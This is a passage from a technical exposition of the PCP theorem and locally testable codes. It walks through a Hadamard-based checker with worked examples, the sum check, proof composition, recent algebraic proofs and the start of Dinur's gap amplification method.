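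Panteleev and Kalachev came to the problem from quantum error correction. They combined two codes on graphs using a product over a group where the order of multiplication matters, and they too relied on a well-connected complex of squares with robust small codes, according to Gay and Jeronimo (2026). Gay and Jeronimo's own paper, *Asymptotically Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes*, constructs locally testable quantum codes with constant rate and distance.

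The number of queries in the 2021 codes was constant but large. First and Lazarovici (2025), in *Good Locally Testable Codes with Small Alphabet and Small Query Size*, found the smallest possible number. Two queries are enough for any alphabet with at least three symbols, and three are enough for codes made of bits. Eli Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and Sudan had already shown that two are not enough for bits.

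### Why these codes did not give a linear-length PCP

Codes whose codewords are only a constant factor longer than the messages did not give PCPs that are only a constant factor longer than the original proof, because testing whether a string is a codeword is a different task from testing whether it describes a correct computation. In *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT*, Gay and Jeronimo (2026) explain what was missing.

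The proof can encode three lists of values from a circuit of logic gates: the gates' first inputs, their second inputs, and their outputs. If the gates compute AND, each output must be the product of the two inputs. With polynomial codes, the verifier can multiply two codewords position by position. The result is a polynomial of at most twice the degree, so it belongs to a code that still has a large distance. Nobody knows of a similar multiplication property for the codes of 2021. The verifier must also check that the output of one gate arrives as the input of the next, which is easier if the code has many symmetries that move values from one position to another.

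Even with multiplication, one wrong gate can go undetected. If every gate is correct, the difference between the product and the claimed outputs is zero at every message position, though it may be non-zero elsewhere in the codeword. If one gate is wrong, the difference can still be a valid codeword that is non-zero at exactly one message position, and random sampling will almost certainly miss that position.

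Gay and Jeronimo construct codes with constant rate, constant distance, a constant number of queries, the multiplication property and a large group of symmetries. Each codeword is split into a fixed number of blocks of equal size, and the first block holds the message. To show that a codeword is zero on its first block, the prover adds several auxiliary codewords, and the verifier spot-checks equations that connect all the codewords. If the equations hold, the first blocks of these codewords together form a codeword of another code with constant distance. A single non-zero entry in the original block then makes a constant fraction of this combined codeword non-zero, so a random query has a good chance of finding a non-zero entry.

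The resulting PCP is longer than the circuit by a factor of log n. This factor comes from recording how values travel along the wires, not from the codes. Whether linear length is possible remains open. Gay and Jeronimo describe the constants in their construction as "astronomical".

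## A complete checker for a small system of equations

The Hadamard code is far longer than the 2021 codes, but it is simple enough to give a complete PCP that a reader can follow by hand. Arora and colleagues designed this PCP as one component of the 1992 proof of the PCP theorem. The verifier checks a proof that a system of quadratic equations has a solution, and it reads 12 bits of that proof however many equations there are.

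### Why quadratic equations are general enough

The variables are 0 or 1 and all arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and adding is the same as subtracting. Here is a small system:

- x₁x₂ = 1
- x₂x₃ = 0
- x₁ + x₃ = 1

The first equation forces x₁ and x₂ to be 1, and the others then force x₃ to be 0. The only solution is 110.

Deciding whether such a system has a solution is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP and that a polynomial-time program can translate every other problem in NP into it. One way to do this starts from 3SAT. The clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" fails only for the values 0, 1, 0, so it holds exactly when (1 + x₁) · x₂ · (1 + x₃) = 0. That product has three factors, one too many for a quadratic equation, but a new variable w splits it into two equations:

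- w = (1 + x₁)x₂
- w(1 + x₃) = 0

Harsha and Cotter (2007), in *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]*, start from a circuit and use one variable per gate, so that an AND gate becomes z = xy and a NOT gate becomes z = 1 + x. The products are essential because a program can solve a system of linear equations in polynomial time by elimination, with no need for a proof.

### The two tables in the proof

The first table, f, is the Hadamard codeword of the solution u, so f(r) is the sum of the bits of u in the positions where the string r has a 1. For the solution 110, the eight entries are 00111100.

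This table gives the verifier any sum of the bits of u with one query, but the equations also contain products. The verifier could find a single product u₁u₂ by looking up u₁ and u₂, but a sum of many equations can contain a number of products proportional to n². The second table, g, therefore lists the sums of products in advance. It has one entry for each n × n grid C of bits:

**g(C) = sum of cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ over all i and j**

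So g is the Hadamard codeword of the n² products uᵢuⱼ. For the solution 110, these products form a grid with the rows 110, 110 and 000, and g(C) is c₁₁ + c₁₂ + c₂₁ + c₂₂. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible grids C, so the whole proof has 8 + 512 = 520 bits. For n variables, it has 2ⁿ + 2^(n²) bits.

The left-hand side of every equation is now a single entry of g. For x₁x₂, it is the entry for the grid with a 1 in row 1, column 2 and 0s elsewhere. Single variables go on the diagonal, because uᵢ² = uᵢ when uᵢ is 0 or 1. For x₁ + x₃, the grid has 1s in the first and third places of the diagonal.

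### Testing that both tables are nearly linear

The verifier first runs the linearity test once on each table, making three queries to each. A table at distance δ from the nearest linear function fails with probability at least δ. If both tables usually pass, f is close to the codeword of some string u, and g is close to the codeword of some grid W.

### Testing that the second table is the product of the first with itself

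So far W could be any grid, with no connection to u. Bun (2023), in *More Hardness of Approximation, Proof of PCP Mini*, at first leaves this problem aside and then repairs it under the heading "Fixing a Lie". The repair uses two random strings r and s. Let rs be the grid with the entry rᵢsⱼ in row i, column j. The verifier checks that

**f(r) · f(s) = g(rs)**

A correct proof always passes, because multiplying out the two sums on the left gives the sum of rᵢsⱼuᵢuⱼ over all i and j.

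Suppose instead that both tables are exactly linear but W is not the grid of products uᵢuⱼ. Let D be the grid of differences between W and the grid of products. At least one row of D contains a 1, and the string s selects an odd number of 1s from that row with probability 1/2. When it does, the parities that s gives for the rows of D form a string that is not all 0s, and r selects an odd number of 1s from this string with probability 1/2. The two sides of the equation then differ, so the test rejects with probability at least 1/4. Arora and colleagues based the test on a method by Rūsiņš Freivalds for checking a matrix multiplication without repeating it.

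The verifier obtains g(rs) by local correction. It picks a random grid M, reads g(rs + M) and g(M), and adds the two values. Reading g(rs) directly would be unsafe because grids of the form rs are rare. With 20 variables, at most 2⁴⁰ of the 2⁴⁰⁰ grids have this form, so a prover could put a convenient false value at every one and the linearity test would almost never detect it. The verifier can read f(r) and f(s) directly because r and s are already random, so the test makes four queries in total.

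### Testing a random sum of the equations

The verifier tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the equations whose coins show heads, and checks only the sum. This takes two queries in total, whereas checking each equation separately would take one query to g per equation, or two with local correction.

If u breaks any equation, the sum is false with probability exactly 1/2. For any one broken equation, we can pair each selection that leaves it out with the same selection plus that equation. Adding a broken equation makes a true sum false and a false sum true, so exactly one selection in each pair gives a false sum. The probability is 1/2 even if only one equation in a million is broken, and more broken equations do not raise it, because two of them cancel when both are in the sum.

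A sum that can take only two values can easily come out right by chance. *The PCP Theorem in Lean*, a plan for writing the proof in a language that lets a program check every step, bounds the error probabilities for any finite field F. For exactly linear tables, a false system passes the random sum test with probability at most 1/|F|, and a false grid passes the product test with probability at most (2|F| − 1)/|F|². These bounds are 1/2 and 3/4 for a field with two elements. For a field with 101 elements they are about 1% and 2%, but each table entry then takes seven bits.

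### A run on a correct proof

Here is one complete run on the system with the solution 110. Commas separate the rows of each grid. In the product test, r is 100 and s is 011. In the last test, the coins select the first and third equations, whose sum is x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₃ = 0.

| Test | Positions read | Bits found | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| f is linear | 011; 110; 101 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| g is linear | (100, 010, 001); (010, 000, 111); (110, 010, 110) | 0, 1, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
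| product, from f | 100; 011 | 1, 1 | 1 · 1 = 1 |
| product, from g | (110, 110, 010); (101, 110, 010) | 0, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1, the same |
| sum of equations | (101, 100, 110); (011, 100, 111) | 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The verifier accepts, as it would for any other coin tosses.

### A cheating table for a false claim

Now take the system

- x₁x₂ = 1
- x₂x₃ = 1
- x₁x₃ = 0

The first two equations force all three variables to be 1, which contradicts the third. If a prover encodes the assignment 111 correctly, both tables are linear and the product test always passes. The sum test then rejects whenever the selection includes the third equation, which happens half the time.

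A cleverer prover keeps f as the codeword of 111 but builds g from a grid that satisfies the equations. The grid's rows are 110, 111 and 111, so it has a 1 wherever the first two equations require one and a 0 in row 1, column 3. Every sum of equations then holds, and the linearity tests always pass because g is a perfect codeword. But g does not encode the products of any string, since it gives u₁u₃ the value 0 and u₃u₁ the value 1.

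The grid differs from the true products of 111 only in row 1, column 3, so the product test catches this cheat exactly when r₁ and s₃ are both 1. For example, with r = 100 and s = 001, the verifier finds f(r) · f(s) = 1 but g(rs) = 0. The test catches the cheat for 16 of the 64 possible pairs, or a quarter, so the general bound of 1/4 cannot be improved. If the prover makes the grid symmetric by also putting a 0 in row 3, column 1, the test catches it for 24 pairs, so the prover does better with the asymmetric grid.

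A prover might also falsify a few well-chosen entries. Suppose it encodes 111 correctly and then changes g at the four grids that stand for sums containing the third equation. If the verifier read those entries directly, the sum test would always pass, and the linearity test would detect the changes at most 2.3% of the time. But with local correction the verifier reads two random entries instead, and the chance that either was changed is at most 2 × 4/512, or 1/64. The sum test therefore still rejects at least 49% of the time.

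### Adding up the queries and the errors

The general analysis has to cover tables that are only close to linear. If the verifier tolerates a distance of up to δ from linear, each entry it reads is wrong with probability at most δ, so the bounds for the product and equation tests are slightly lower than for perfect codewords.

| Test | Queries | Fault it is meant to find | Rejects with probability at least |
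|---|---|---|---|
| linearity of f | 3 | f is further than δ from linear | δ |
| linearity of g | 3 | g is further than δ from linear | δ |
| product | 4 | W is not the grid of products of u | 1/4 − 4δ |
| sum of equations | 2 | u breaks an equation | 1/2 − 2δ |

The total is 12 queries. Harsha and Cotter count 14, because they look up the single variables in f, which takes two more.

If the claim is false, every proof has at least one of these faults, so the probability of rejection is at least the smallest number in the last column. The best choice is δ = 1/20, where δ and 1/4 − 4δ are equal. The verifier then rejects every proof of a false claim with probability at least 5%. Fourteen runs, with 168 queries in total, bring the soundness error below one half. Arora and colleagues used a weaker form of the linearity theorem and obtained a rejection probability of at least 1/36, which would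 require 25 runs and 300 queries to bring the error below one half.

Many lecturers use more queries to keep the argument simple. *PCP based on Linearity Testing* (Hansen and Rasmussen, 2010) repeats the linearity test enough times that a table fails with probability 0.9 unless it agrees with a linear function on 99.9% of its entries. This takes 2,302 repetitions per table, or 13,812 queries for both tables, but the later tests can then treat both as almost perfectly linear. The whole checker has a soundness error of 0.4. Both versions prove the same theorem, because neither the number of queries nor the soundness error depends on the size of the system.

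If the verifier accepts a proof with probability above 95%, Harsha and Cotter's argument shows that f is close to the codeword of a solution, which is stronger than showing that a solution exists. Anyone with access to the proof can recover bit i of that solution by locally correcting f at the string that has a 1 only in position i.

The same step turns the checker into a PCP of proximity for a particular assignment w. The verifier picks a random i, reads wᵢ, and compares it with the corrected bit from f, which adds three queries. For example, to check w₃ when the solution is 110, the verifier might read f(100) and f(101), which are both 1, and add them to get 0.

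### The length of the proof

The number of queries is constant, but the length of the proof grows extremely fast with the number of variables:

| Variables | Bits in the proof |
|---|---|
| 3 | 520 |
| 4 | 65,552 |
| 5 | 33,554,464 |
| 6 | about 69 billion |
| 10 | about 10³⁰ |
| 20 | about 10¹²⁰ |

The first, three-clause 3SAT example needs three extra variables when written as quadratic equations, for a total of six. Its ordinary proof is the three-bit string 001, but its proof in the new format takes up 8.6 gigabytes. Since uᵢuⱼ and uⱼuᵢ are the same, the prover could store one entry per pair and lower the exponent from n² to n(n + 1)/2. For 20 variables that still leaves 2²¹⁰ bits, while trying every possible solution takes only about a million attempts and needs no proof.

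The verifier stays fast because an address has only 400 bits even in a table of 2⁴⁰⁰ entries. But it tosses 4n² + 4n coins, plus one for each equation, which is far more than the PCP theorem allows. The three-variable example needs 51 tosses, so its list of constraints would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. The translation into constraints gives a constant gap but takes more than polynomial time, so it does not show that approximating MAX-3SAT is hard.

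The format is therefore practical only for very small claims. Goldreich (2025), in *Proving the PCP Theorem with 1.5 proof compositions*, notes that the original proof of the PCP theorem uses this Hadamard-based checker last, after other steps have made the remaining check tiny. Exponentially long encodings still appear in the newest proofs. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, apply a related one to strings of about log log n bits. When n is a million, that is a little over four bits, and the format described here needs only 65,552 bits for a system with four variables.

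## Shortening the proof with polynomials and composition, 1990 to 1992

Two ideas make the check of a long proof small enough for the Hadamard-based checker to handle. Encoding the proof with polynomials cuts the number of queries to a power of log n while keeping the proof polynomial in length, and composition then reduces how much the checker must read. Researchers developed both ideas in about two and a half years, and the first came from work on interactive proofs, in which a prover and a verifier exchange messages.

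### Proofs as conversations

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs, in which the verifier tosses coins and questions the prover. László Babai independently introduced a similar model that year. Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon found a good example, in which the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, renames its points at random, shows the prover the result, and asks which of the two it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. Nobody knew a short written proof for claims of this kind.

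Three years later, Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson let the verifier question several provers who cannot talk to each other. Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser showed that such a verifier can check exactly the same claims as one that looks up positions in a fixed string. The string may be exponentially long, because the verifier only has to write down the addresses of the positions it reads. Arora and Safra trace the definition of a PCP back to this work.

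Most people took interactive proofs to be only a slight extension of NP, according to O'Donnell, in *A history of the PCP Theorem*. There was even a formal obstacle to proving otherwise. Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle, a source of answers that every party may ask, in whose presence interactive proofs cannot handle all claims of the form "no short proof exists". A proof that they can handle such claims in the ordinary world would need a method that fails when everyone may ask an arbitrary oracle. Four e-mails in just over seven weeks supplied one. O'Donnell, who warns that the history probably contains inaccuracies, dates them as follows:

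- On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan showed that a verifier with several provers can check the value of the permanent, a number that is at least as hard to compute as any NP problem is to solve.
- On 13 December, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Carsten Lund showed that one prover is enough.
- On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended this to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is the theorem IP = PSPACE.
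- On 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that a polynomial-time verifier with several provers, or with a fixed string, can check any claim that has an exponentially long proof.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Shamir's proof and the later ones turn logical formulas into polynomials, a step called arithmetisation. As with the quadratic equations, each clause becomes a product, which is 1 for the string that breaks the clause and 0 for the other seven. The three clauses of the first 3SAT example fail for 010, 100 and 111. Subtracting their products from 1 gives

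**p = 1 − (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃) − x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) − x₁x₂x₃**

which is 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other. (If one assignment can break several clauses, the polynomial has to be a product with one factor per clause.) The sum of p over all eight assignments is the number of satisfying ones, which is 5. With 300 variables, the sum would have 2³⁰⁰ terms.

The sum check, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented, lets a verifier test a claim about such a sum with very little work. It works because a polynomial, unlike a logical formula, also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose a prover falsely claims that the sum is 0, which would mean that no assignment satisfies the formula, and let all arithmetic be modulo 101. The prover first leaves x₁ open, sums over the other two variables, and states the result as a polynomial in x₁. The verifier checks that this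 polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number for x₁, and the prover does the same with x₂ open, and then with x₃. When every variable has a value, the verifier computes p once by itself.

| Open variable | Correct polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Random choice | Prover's value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 − x₁ | 3 − 6x₁ | 10 | 44 | 94 |
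| x₂ | 9x₂ − 8 | 20 + 4x₂ | 3 | 32 | 19 |
| x₃ | 48 + 24x₃ | 10 + 12x₃ | 5 | 70 | 67 |

The prover's polynomials pass the check in each round: 3 − 3 = 0, then 20 + 24 = 44, then 10 + 22 = 32. But p(10, 3, 5) is 67 and the prover is committed to 70, so the verifier rejects. A polynomial that fits the false total must differ from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one number. Unless the verifier picks that number, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round. Over three rounds, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%.

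The prover turns the conversation into a written proof by listing in advance its answers to all the verifier's possible random choices. Suppose the verifier is checking the sum of a polynomial in m variables over a grid Hᵐ, where H is a small set of field elements. Moshkovitz calculates in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* that the verifier makes (m + 1)(|H| + 1) + 2 queries instead of |H|ᵐ. For a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points, that is 406 queries instead of a million.

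### From exponentially long proofs to ordinary ones

Babai, Fortnow and Lund had to handle exponentially long formulas, which no verifier could read. Apon explains in *From IP=PSPACE to NP=PCP(log, 1)* that a short program can still compute any single clause, and that arithmetising this program gives the verifier a polynomial it can evaluate quickly. The assignment has one bit for every k-bit address. The prover extends it to a polynomial in k variables with degree at most 1 in each. For two-bit addresses and the bits 1, 0, 0, 1, this polynomial is 1 − x − y + 2xy. Changing the last bit to 0 subtracts xy, which changes the value wherever neither x nor y is zero, or at 98% of all points over the field with 101 elements. The verifier uses random lines to test whether the prover's table of values is close to a polynomial of this kind. It then runs the sum check and looks up the extended assignment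 at the few points that the sum check leaves to be checked.

In 1991, two groups scaled this down to NP. Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy limited the verifier's running time to a power of log n. A verifier that fast cannot read the whole claim, so they required the claim to be written in an error-correcting code too, where a few random reads give information about all of it. Uriel Feige, Goldwasser, László Lovász, Safra and Szegedy instead let the verifier read the whole claim and limited its coin flips and queries to about log n · log log n each. From this they derived their result on cliques. But a verifier with that many coin flips has about n^(log log n) possible coin sequences, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial, so they could only call the clique problem "almost" NP-hard to approximate. Removing the log log n factor would show that it was NP-hard to approximate.

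The extra factor comes from writing addresses in binary, which requires a polynomial in log₂ n variables over a field with about (log₂ n)² elements. Its table has n^(2 log₂ log₂ n) entries. Beame and Sabharwal describe the remedy of writing addresses with log n different symbols instead of two, so that the polynomial needs only log n/log log n variables. The field must grow to about (log n)⁴ elements, but the table shrinks to about n⁴ entries. Binary addresses give a table of n⁸ entries when n is 2¹⁶ and n¹⁶ entries when n is 2²⁵⁶, while the exponent for the larger alphabet stays at 4. However, the polynomial's degree increases, and the number of queries rises to about (log n)³.

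### All the clauses in one sum

Goldreich gives a modern version of the resulting verifier for 3SAT. The prover places the n bits of its assignment on a grid Hᵐ, with 0 for true and 1 for false. It then writes a table of the values of Â, the polynomial with degree at most |H| − 1 in each variable that matches the assignment on the grid. The verifier runs the line test to check that the table is close to a polynomial of low degree.

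Let Φ(c, x, y, z) be 1 if clause c contains the three variables stored at x, y and z, and 0 otherwise. Goldreich first removes negations by giving each negated variable a bit of its own, so that a clause fails exactly when its three bits are all 1. The assignment then satisfies the formula if and only if

**Φ(c, x, y, z) · Â(x) · Â(y) · Â(z) = 0**

for all c, x, y and z on the grid. Adding up all these terms would not be safe, because broken clauses can cancel: modulo 101, a total of 101 of them adds up to 0. So the verifier multiplies the terms by coefficients that it derives from about log n coin tosses. This serves the same purpose as the random selection of equations in the Hadamard-based checker. It then runs the sum check on the result, and at the end it needs only one value of Φ, which it computes itself, and three values of Â.

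For a formula with a million variables and a million clauses, each of c, x, y and z has three coordinates on a 100 × 100 × 100 grid, so the sum has 12 variables and 10²⁴ terms. By Moshkovitz's formula, the verifier reads 1,315 field elements. A field with 2¹⁸ elements keeps the error of the sum check below 1%. Each element then takes 18 bits, so the verifier reads 23,670 bits. Even with the line test added, this is far less than the million bits of the ordinary proof, but the number of bits read grows with n.

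### Checking the check

Once this verifier has tossed its coins, it knows which positions it would read, and it has a small circuit that decides whether to accept what it finds there. Arora and Safra observed that "this circuit accepts these symbols" is also a claim with a proof, and a far smaller claim than the original one. A second verifier can therefore check it without reading the symbols in full. Their first draft called this recursive proof checking, and the name is now composition. It works as follows:

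- The prover writes each symbol of the outer proof in an error-correcting code that suits the inner verifier.
- For every possible sequence of outer coins, the prover adds an inner proof that the symbols at the chosen positions satisfy the circuit.
- The verifier tosses the outer coins, computes the positions and the circuit, and runs the inner verifier on the encoded symbols and the matching inner proof.

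If the outer verifier's coin flips have nᶜ possible outcomes, there are nᶜ inner proofs, so the total length is polynomial as long as each inner proof has polynomial length. Arora and Safra run each verifier twice to lower its soundness error to 1/4. The composed verifier accepts a false claim only if at least one of the two verifiers fails, which happens with probability at most 1/2.

The inner proof has to be a PCP of proximity. An ordinary PCP would show only that some symbols satisfy the circuit, which is true of nearly every circuit, so the prover could use contradictory values for the same symbol in different checks. A PCP of proximity tests the symbols actually in the outer proof, which all the checks share.

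Arora and Safra composed verifiers several times in a row, which cut the time to decide whether to accept from about 2^((log n)^(1/2)) steps to 2^((log n)^(1/4)) and then 2^((log n)^(1/8)). For n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, ignoring constants, these are 2²⁵⁶, 2¹⁶ and 2⁴ steps. The number of queries stayed at about √(log n), or 256 in this example, because the composed verifier still has to open every symbol that the outer one would have read. Their final verifier tosses about log n coins and reads slightly more than √(log n) bits. The number of coins could not have fallen in the same way, because if the numbers of coins and queries were both of smaller order than log n, a program could turn every claim into a much shorter one, and repeating this would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

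### Reading many points with one query

Composition can reach a constant number of queries only if the outer verifier reads a constant number of symbols, though each symbol may be large. The algebraic verifier reads many small symbols. Arora and colleagues combined these into a few large ones by drawing curves through their positions in the proof, using ideas from Dror Lapidot and Shamir and from Feige and Lovász.

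Suppose the verifier needs the values of a polynomial of degree 297 at ten scattered points. It draws a curve of degree 10 through those points and one more point chosen at random. Along the curve, the values form a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 2,970. The prover has listed its 2,971 coefficients as a single symbol, so one query gives all ten values. The verifier then compares the symbol with the main table at a random point of the curve. If any of the ten values is wrong, the prover's polynomial agrees with the correct one at no more than 2,970 points, or about 1% of a field with 2¹⁸ elements. The extra random point makes the position checked in the main table nearly uniformly random, so the prover cannot prepare that position in advance.

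Bundling also makes the outer verifier robust, which means that when the claim is false, the symbols it reads are usually far from any it would accept. Composition requires this because the inner verifier reads only a few bits and cannot detect a smaller discrepancy. Without bundling, the algebraic verifier is not robust. A prover can fill the sum-check tables correctly for a total that is not 0, and then changing just one of the 1,315 numbers the verifier reads, less than 0.1% of them, makes the first equation hold. If the verifier instead reads three large symbols of equal length, each encoded in a code with distance 1/2, replacing even one symbol with another changes at least a sixth of the bits.

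### Counting down to a constant

The final proof composes the algebraic verifier with itself and then with the Hadamard-based verifier. In the first composition, the inner claim is only (log n)ᵏ bits long for some constant k. The logarithm of that length is k · log log n, so the algebraic verifier can check the claim by reading a power of log log n bits. In the second composition, the Hadamard-based verifier tosses about four times the square of that number of coins, which is still a power of log log n and so grows more slowly than log n.

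| Verifier | Coins, up to constants | Bits it reads |
|---|---|---|
| algebraic | log n | a power of log n |
| algebraic, composed with itself | log n | a power of log log n |
| the same, composed with the Hadamard-based one | log n + a power of log log n | a constant |

Beame and Sabharwal get the same count by composing in the opposite order. They start with the Hadamard-based checker as the inner verifier, then use the result as a new inner verifier.

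The first composition is necessary. If the Hadamard-based checker were placed directly inside the algebraic one, the combined checker would toss (log n)^c coins for some c > 1, and the proof would be longer than any polynomial in n.

This example ignores constants and assumes that the algebraic verifier reads (log₂ m)³ bits to check a claim of length m. If log₂ n is 2⁵⁰, the first check has 2¹⁵⁰ bits, and one composition reduces this to 150³ = 3,375,000. The Hadamard-based checker then tosses about 4.6 × 10¹³ coins, which is about 4% of log₂ n. Without the composition, it would toss 2³⁰². No real claim is long enough for log₂ n to be near 2⁵⁰. If log₂ n is 1,000, the same calculation gives about three billion extra coins. The example illustrates how the quantities grow, but the 1992 proof is still not usable at ordinary sizes.

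O'Donnell notes that The New York Times reported the theorem on 7 April 1992, six months before the conference where both groups presented their papers.

### Fewer compositions since 2025

In Goldreich's view, the need for two compositions appears to be a coincidence of which verifiers were available. The algebraic verifier makes too many queries, and the Hadamard-based one tosses too many coins. One composition would be enough if the inner verifier made a constant number of queries and its number of coin tosses grew only as a small power of the length of the claim it checks. If that power were the tenth root, for instance, checking a claim of (log n)¹⁰ bits would take on the order of log n coin tosses.

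Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2025), in *Ideals, Macaulay Bases, and PCPs*, constructed such a verifier and obtained the first proof of the theorem with a single composition. They replaced the sum check with an algebraic identity. A polynomial that is 0 at every point with coordinates 0 and 1 can always be written as

**h₁ · (x₁² − x₁) + … + hₘ · (xₘ² − xₘ)**

without any term of higher degree than the polynomial itself. For example, x²y − xy equals y(x² − x). An earlier protocol by Eli Ben-Sasson and Sudan asks the prover for a table of each hᵢ and compares the two sides at a random point, which takes a number of queries proportional to m. Amireddy and colleagues have the prover combine all the hᵢ into one polynomial, h₁y₁ + … + hₘyₘ, with new variables yᵢ. Setting each yᵢ to xᵢ² − xᵢ gives the whole right-hand side at once, so the number of queries is constant.

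They also changed which points hold the assignment. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points, a million bits give a polynomial in 3 variables of degree up to 297. The alternative uses three blocks of 99 variables each and places the bits at the points that have at most one 1 in each block and 0s elsewhere. There are again 100³ such points, but any million bits now give a polynomial in 297 variables of degree at most 3. Because the degree is low, the field and the symbols can have constant size, but the table is much longer, since it lists the values at all points of a 297-dimensional space. With c blocks, the verifier needs about n^(2/c) coins, and c can be any constant.

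The same construction thus provides both verifiers, using the grid for the outer one and the blocks for the inner one. Both read a constant number of symbols from the start, so the proof needs no curves. It also does not need the Hadamard-based checker.

Later in November 2025, Goldreich constructed a similar inner verifier differently. It keeps the sum check but uses a constant number of variables, a large grid, and a Hadamard encoding of each answer. Most of the tests evaluate a one-variable polynomial at a point. The value is a linear combination of the polynomial's coefficients, and the verifier can recover any such combination of bits from a Hadamard codeword with two reads. The exception is the product of three values of Â at the end of the sum check, for which the prover adds a table of sums of threefold products of bits. The verifier tests this table much as the Hadamard-based checker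 tests its second table. Whether the encoding step counts as a composition is debatable, so Goldreich's title refers to 1.5 compositions.

The algebraic proof that Amireddy and colleagues published in August 2026 has no general composition step. The remaining difficulty was the line test, because the polynomial along a line has too many coefficients for the Hadamard code. They replace each power of the variable t with a product of new variables, one for each digit of the exponent. In base 10, t⁴⁷² becomes a₂b₇c₄, where a₂ stands for t², b₇ for t⁷⁰ and c₄ for t⁴⁰⁰. A polynomial of degree below 1,000 becomes one of degree 3 in 30 variables. Its table has |F|³⁰ entries, compared with |F|¹⁰⁰⁰ for a table of all linear combinations of the coefficients. A constant number of queries is enough to test the smaller table. Their October 2026 revision corrected an error in one lemma and changed the tests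 to match. The instructions for the verifier and for an honest prover take up about a page each.

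## Shortening the proof by amplifying the gap

Dinur's *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (2005; journal version 2007) gives a different proof of the PCP theorem, which works directly on the list of constraints and uses no low-degree polynomials. The proof starts from a list in which a false claim may break only one constraint, and repeatedly applies the same transformation. Each round lengthens the list by a constant factor and at least doubles the gap (the fraction of constraints that even the best assignment breaks when the claim is false), until the gap reaches some constant. Radhakrishnan and Sudan contrast this proof, which keeps the symbols small and has to enlarge a tiny gap, with the algebraic proof, which keeps a large gap throughout and has to shrink its large symbols.

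### Constraint graphs

In a constraint graph, each vertex is a variable that takes a value from a fixed alphabet, and each edge places a constraint on the two variables it connects. In 3-colouring, for example, the alphabet is three colours, and the two ends of every edge must have different colours. Dinur starts from 3-colouring because every problem in NP reduces to it.

If four vertices are all linked to each other, three colours are not enough, but the best colouring breaks only one of the six edges, so the gap is 1/6. In a network with m edges, the gap can be as small as 1/m.

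The verifier for a constraint graph picks a random edge and reads the symbols at its two ends. Dinur's proof returns to this form after every round, so the verifier never needs more than two queries.

### Why not combine all the constraints?

An obvious way to enlarge the gap is to combine t old constraints into each new one, which holds only if all t do. As long as the gap is small, this multiplies it by about t. But getting from 1/m to a constant in one step would require t to be close to m. Each new constraint would then involve a constant fraction of all the variables, as *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* points out, and the verifier could no longer check one by reading only a few bits.

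Dinur therefore keeps t constant and repeats the step. But using every combination of constraints would still make the list too long. With t = 2, each round would square its length, and 17 rounds would raise the length to the power 131,072. So Dinur uses only the combinations that form a walk through the network. If every vertex has d edges, the number of walks with t steps is only dᵗ⁻¹ times the number of edges.

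### Expanders

Walks are a good selection only if the network is well connected. The network's expansion, h, is the smallest ratio of edges leaving S to vertices in S, over all nonempty sets S of at most half the vertices. An expander is a network with constant degree d whose expansion stays above a fixed positive number however many vertices it has. A ring is not an expander, because only two edges leave a contiguous half of it, however long the ring is. A random network of constant degree usually is one, and deterministic algorithms can also construct expanders in polynomial time.

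Suppose a network has a million edges, 1,000 of them with broken constraints. A single random edge is broken with probability 0.1%, and 100 independent random edges include a broken one with probability 9.5%. But if the network is a ring, the broken edges might all be next to each other. A random stretch of 100 neighbouring edges then includes a broken one with probability 0.11%, barely higher than for a single edge.

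On an expander, the position of a random walk quickly becomes almost independent of where it was before. If a walk has just crossed a broken edge, the probability that the k-th edge after it is also broken is at most

**(fraction of broken edges) + λᵏ⁻¹**

where λ is a number below 1 that depends on the expansion and the degree. The walk can therefore meet a short cluster of broken edges, but not a long one. Let N be the number of broken edges on a random 100-step walk. Its average is 0.1 in any network where all vertices have the same degree. The question is whether many walks meet one broken edge each or a few walks meet dozens, and the following inequality gives the answer:

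**Pr[N > 0] ≥ (average of N)² / (average of N²)**

With λ = 1/2, the average of N² is at most 0.51, so a walk meets a broken edge with probability at least 0.01/0.51, which is more than 1.9%. This is at least 19 times the probability for a single edge, wherever the broken edges are.

### Preparing the network

The constraint graph at the start of a round is usually not an expander, and some variables may appear in a huge number of constraints. Dinur first splits a variable that appears in 1,000 constraints into 1,000 copies, one for each constraint, and adds edges that require the copies to be equal.

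Dinur arranges these edges as an expander, a trick that goes back to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, because in a ring the prover could give one value to 500 neighbouring copies and another to the rest while breaking only two equality constraints. Many edges of an expander leave any large group of copies, so a prover who gives the copies conflicting values breaks many constraints. If the copies mostly agree, their most common values form an assignment to the original variables, which breaks at least the original fraction of constraints. Either way, the gap shrinks by at most a constant factor.

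Next, Dinur adds the edges of another expander that covers the whole network, and a loop from each vertex to itself. The constraints on these new edges always hold, so they shrink the gap, again by a constant factor. For example, if each vertex had four edges and gains four more, the gap halves.

### Checking a whole walk with two queries

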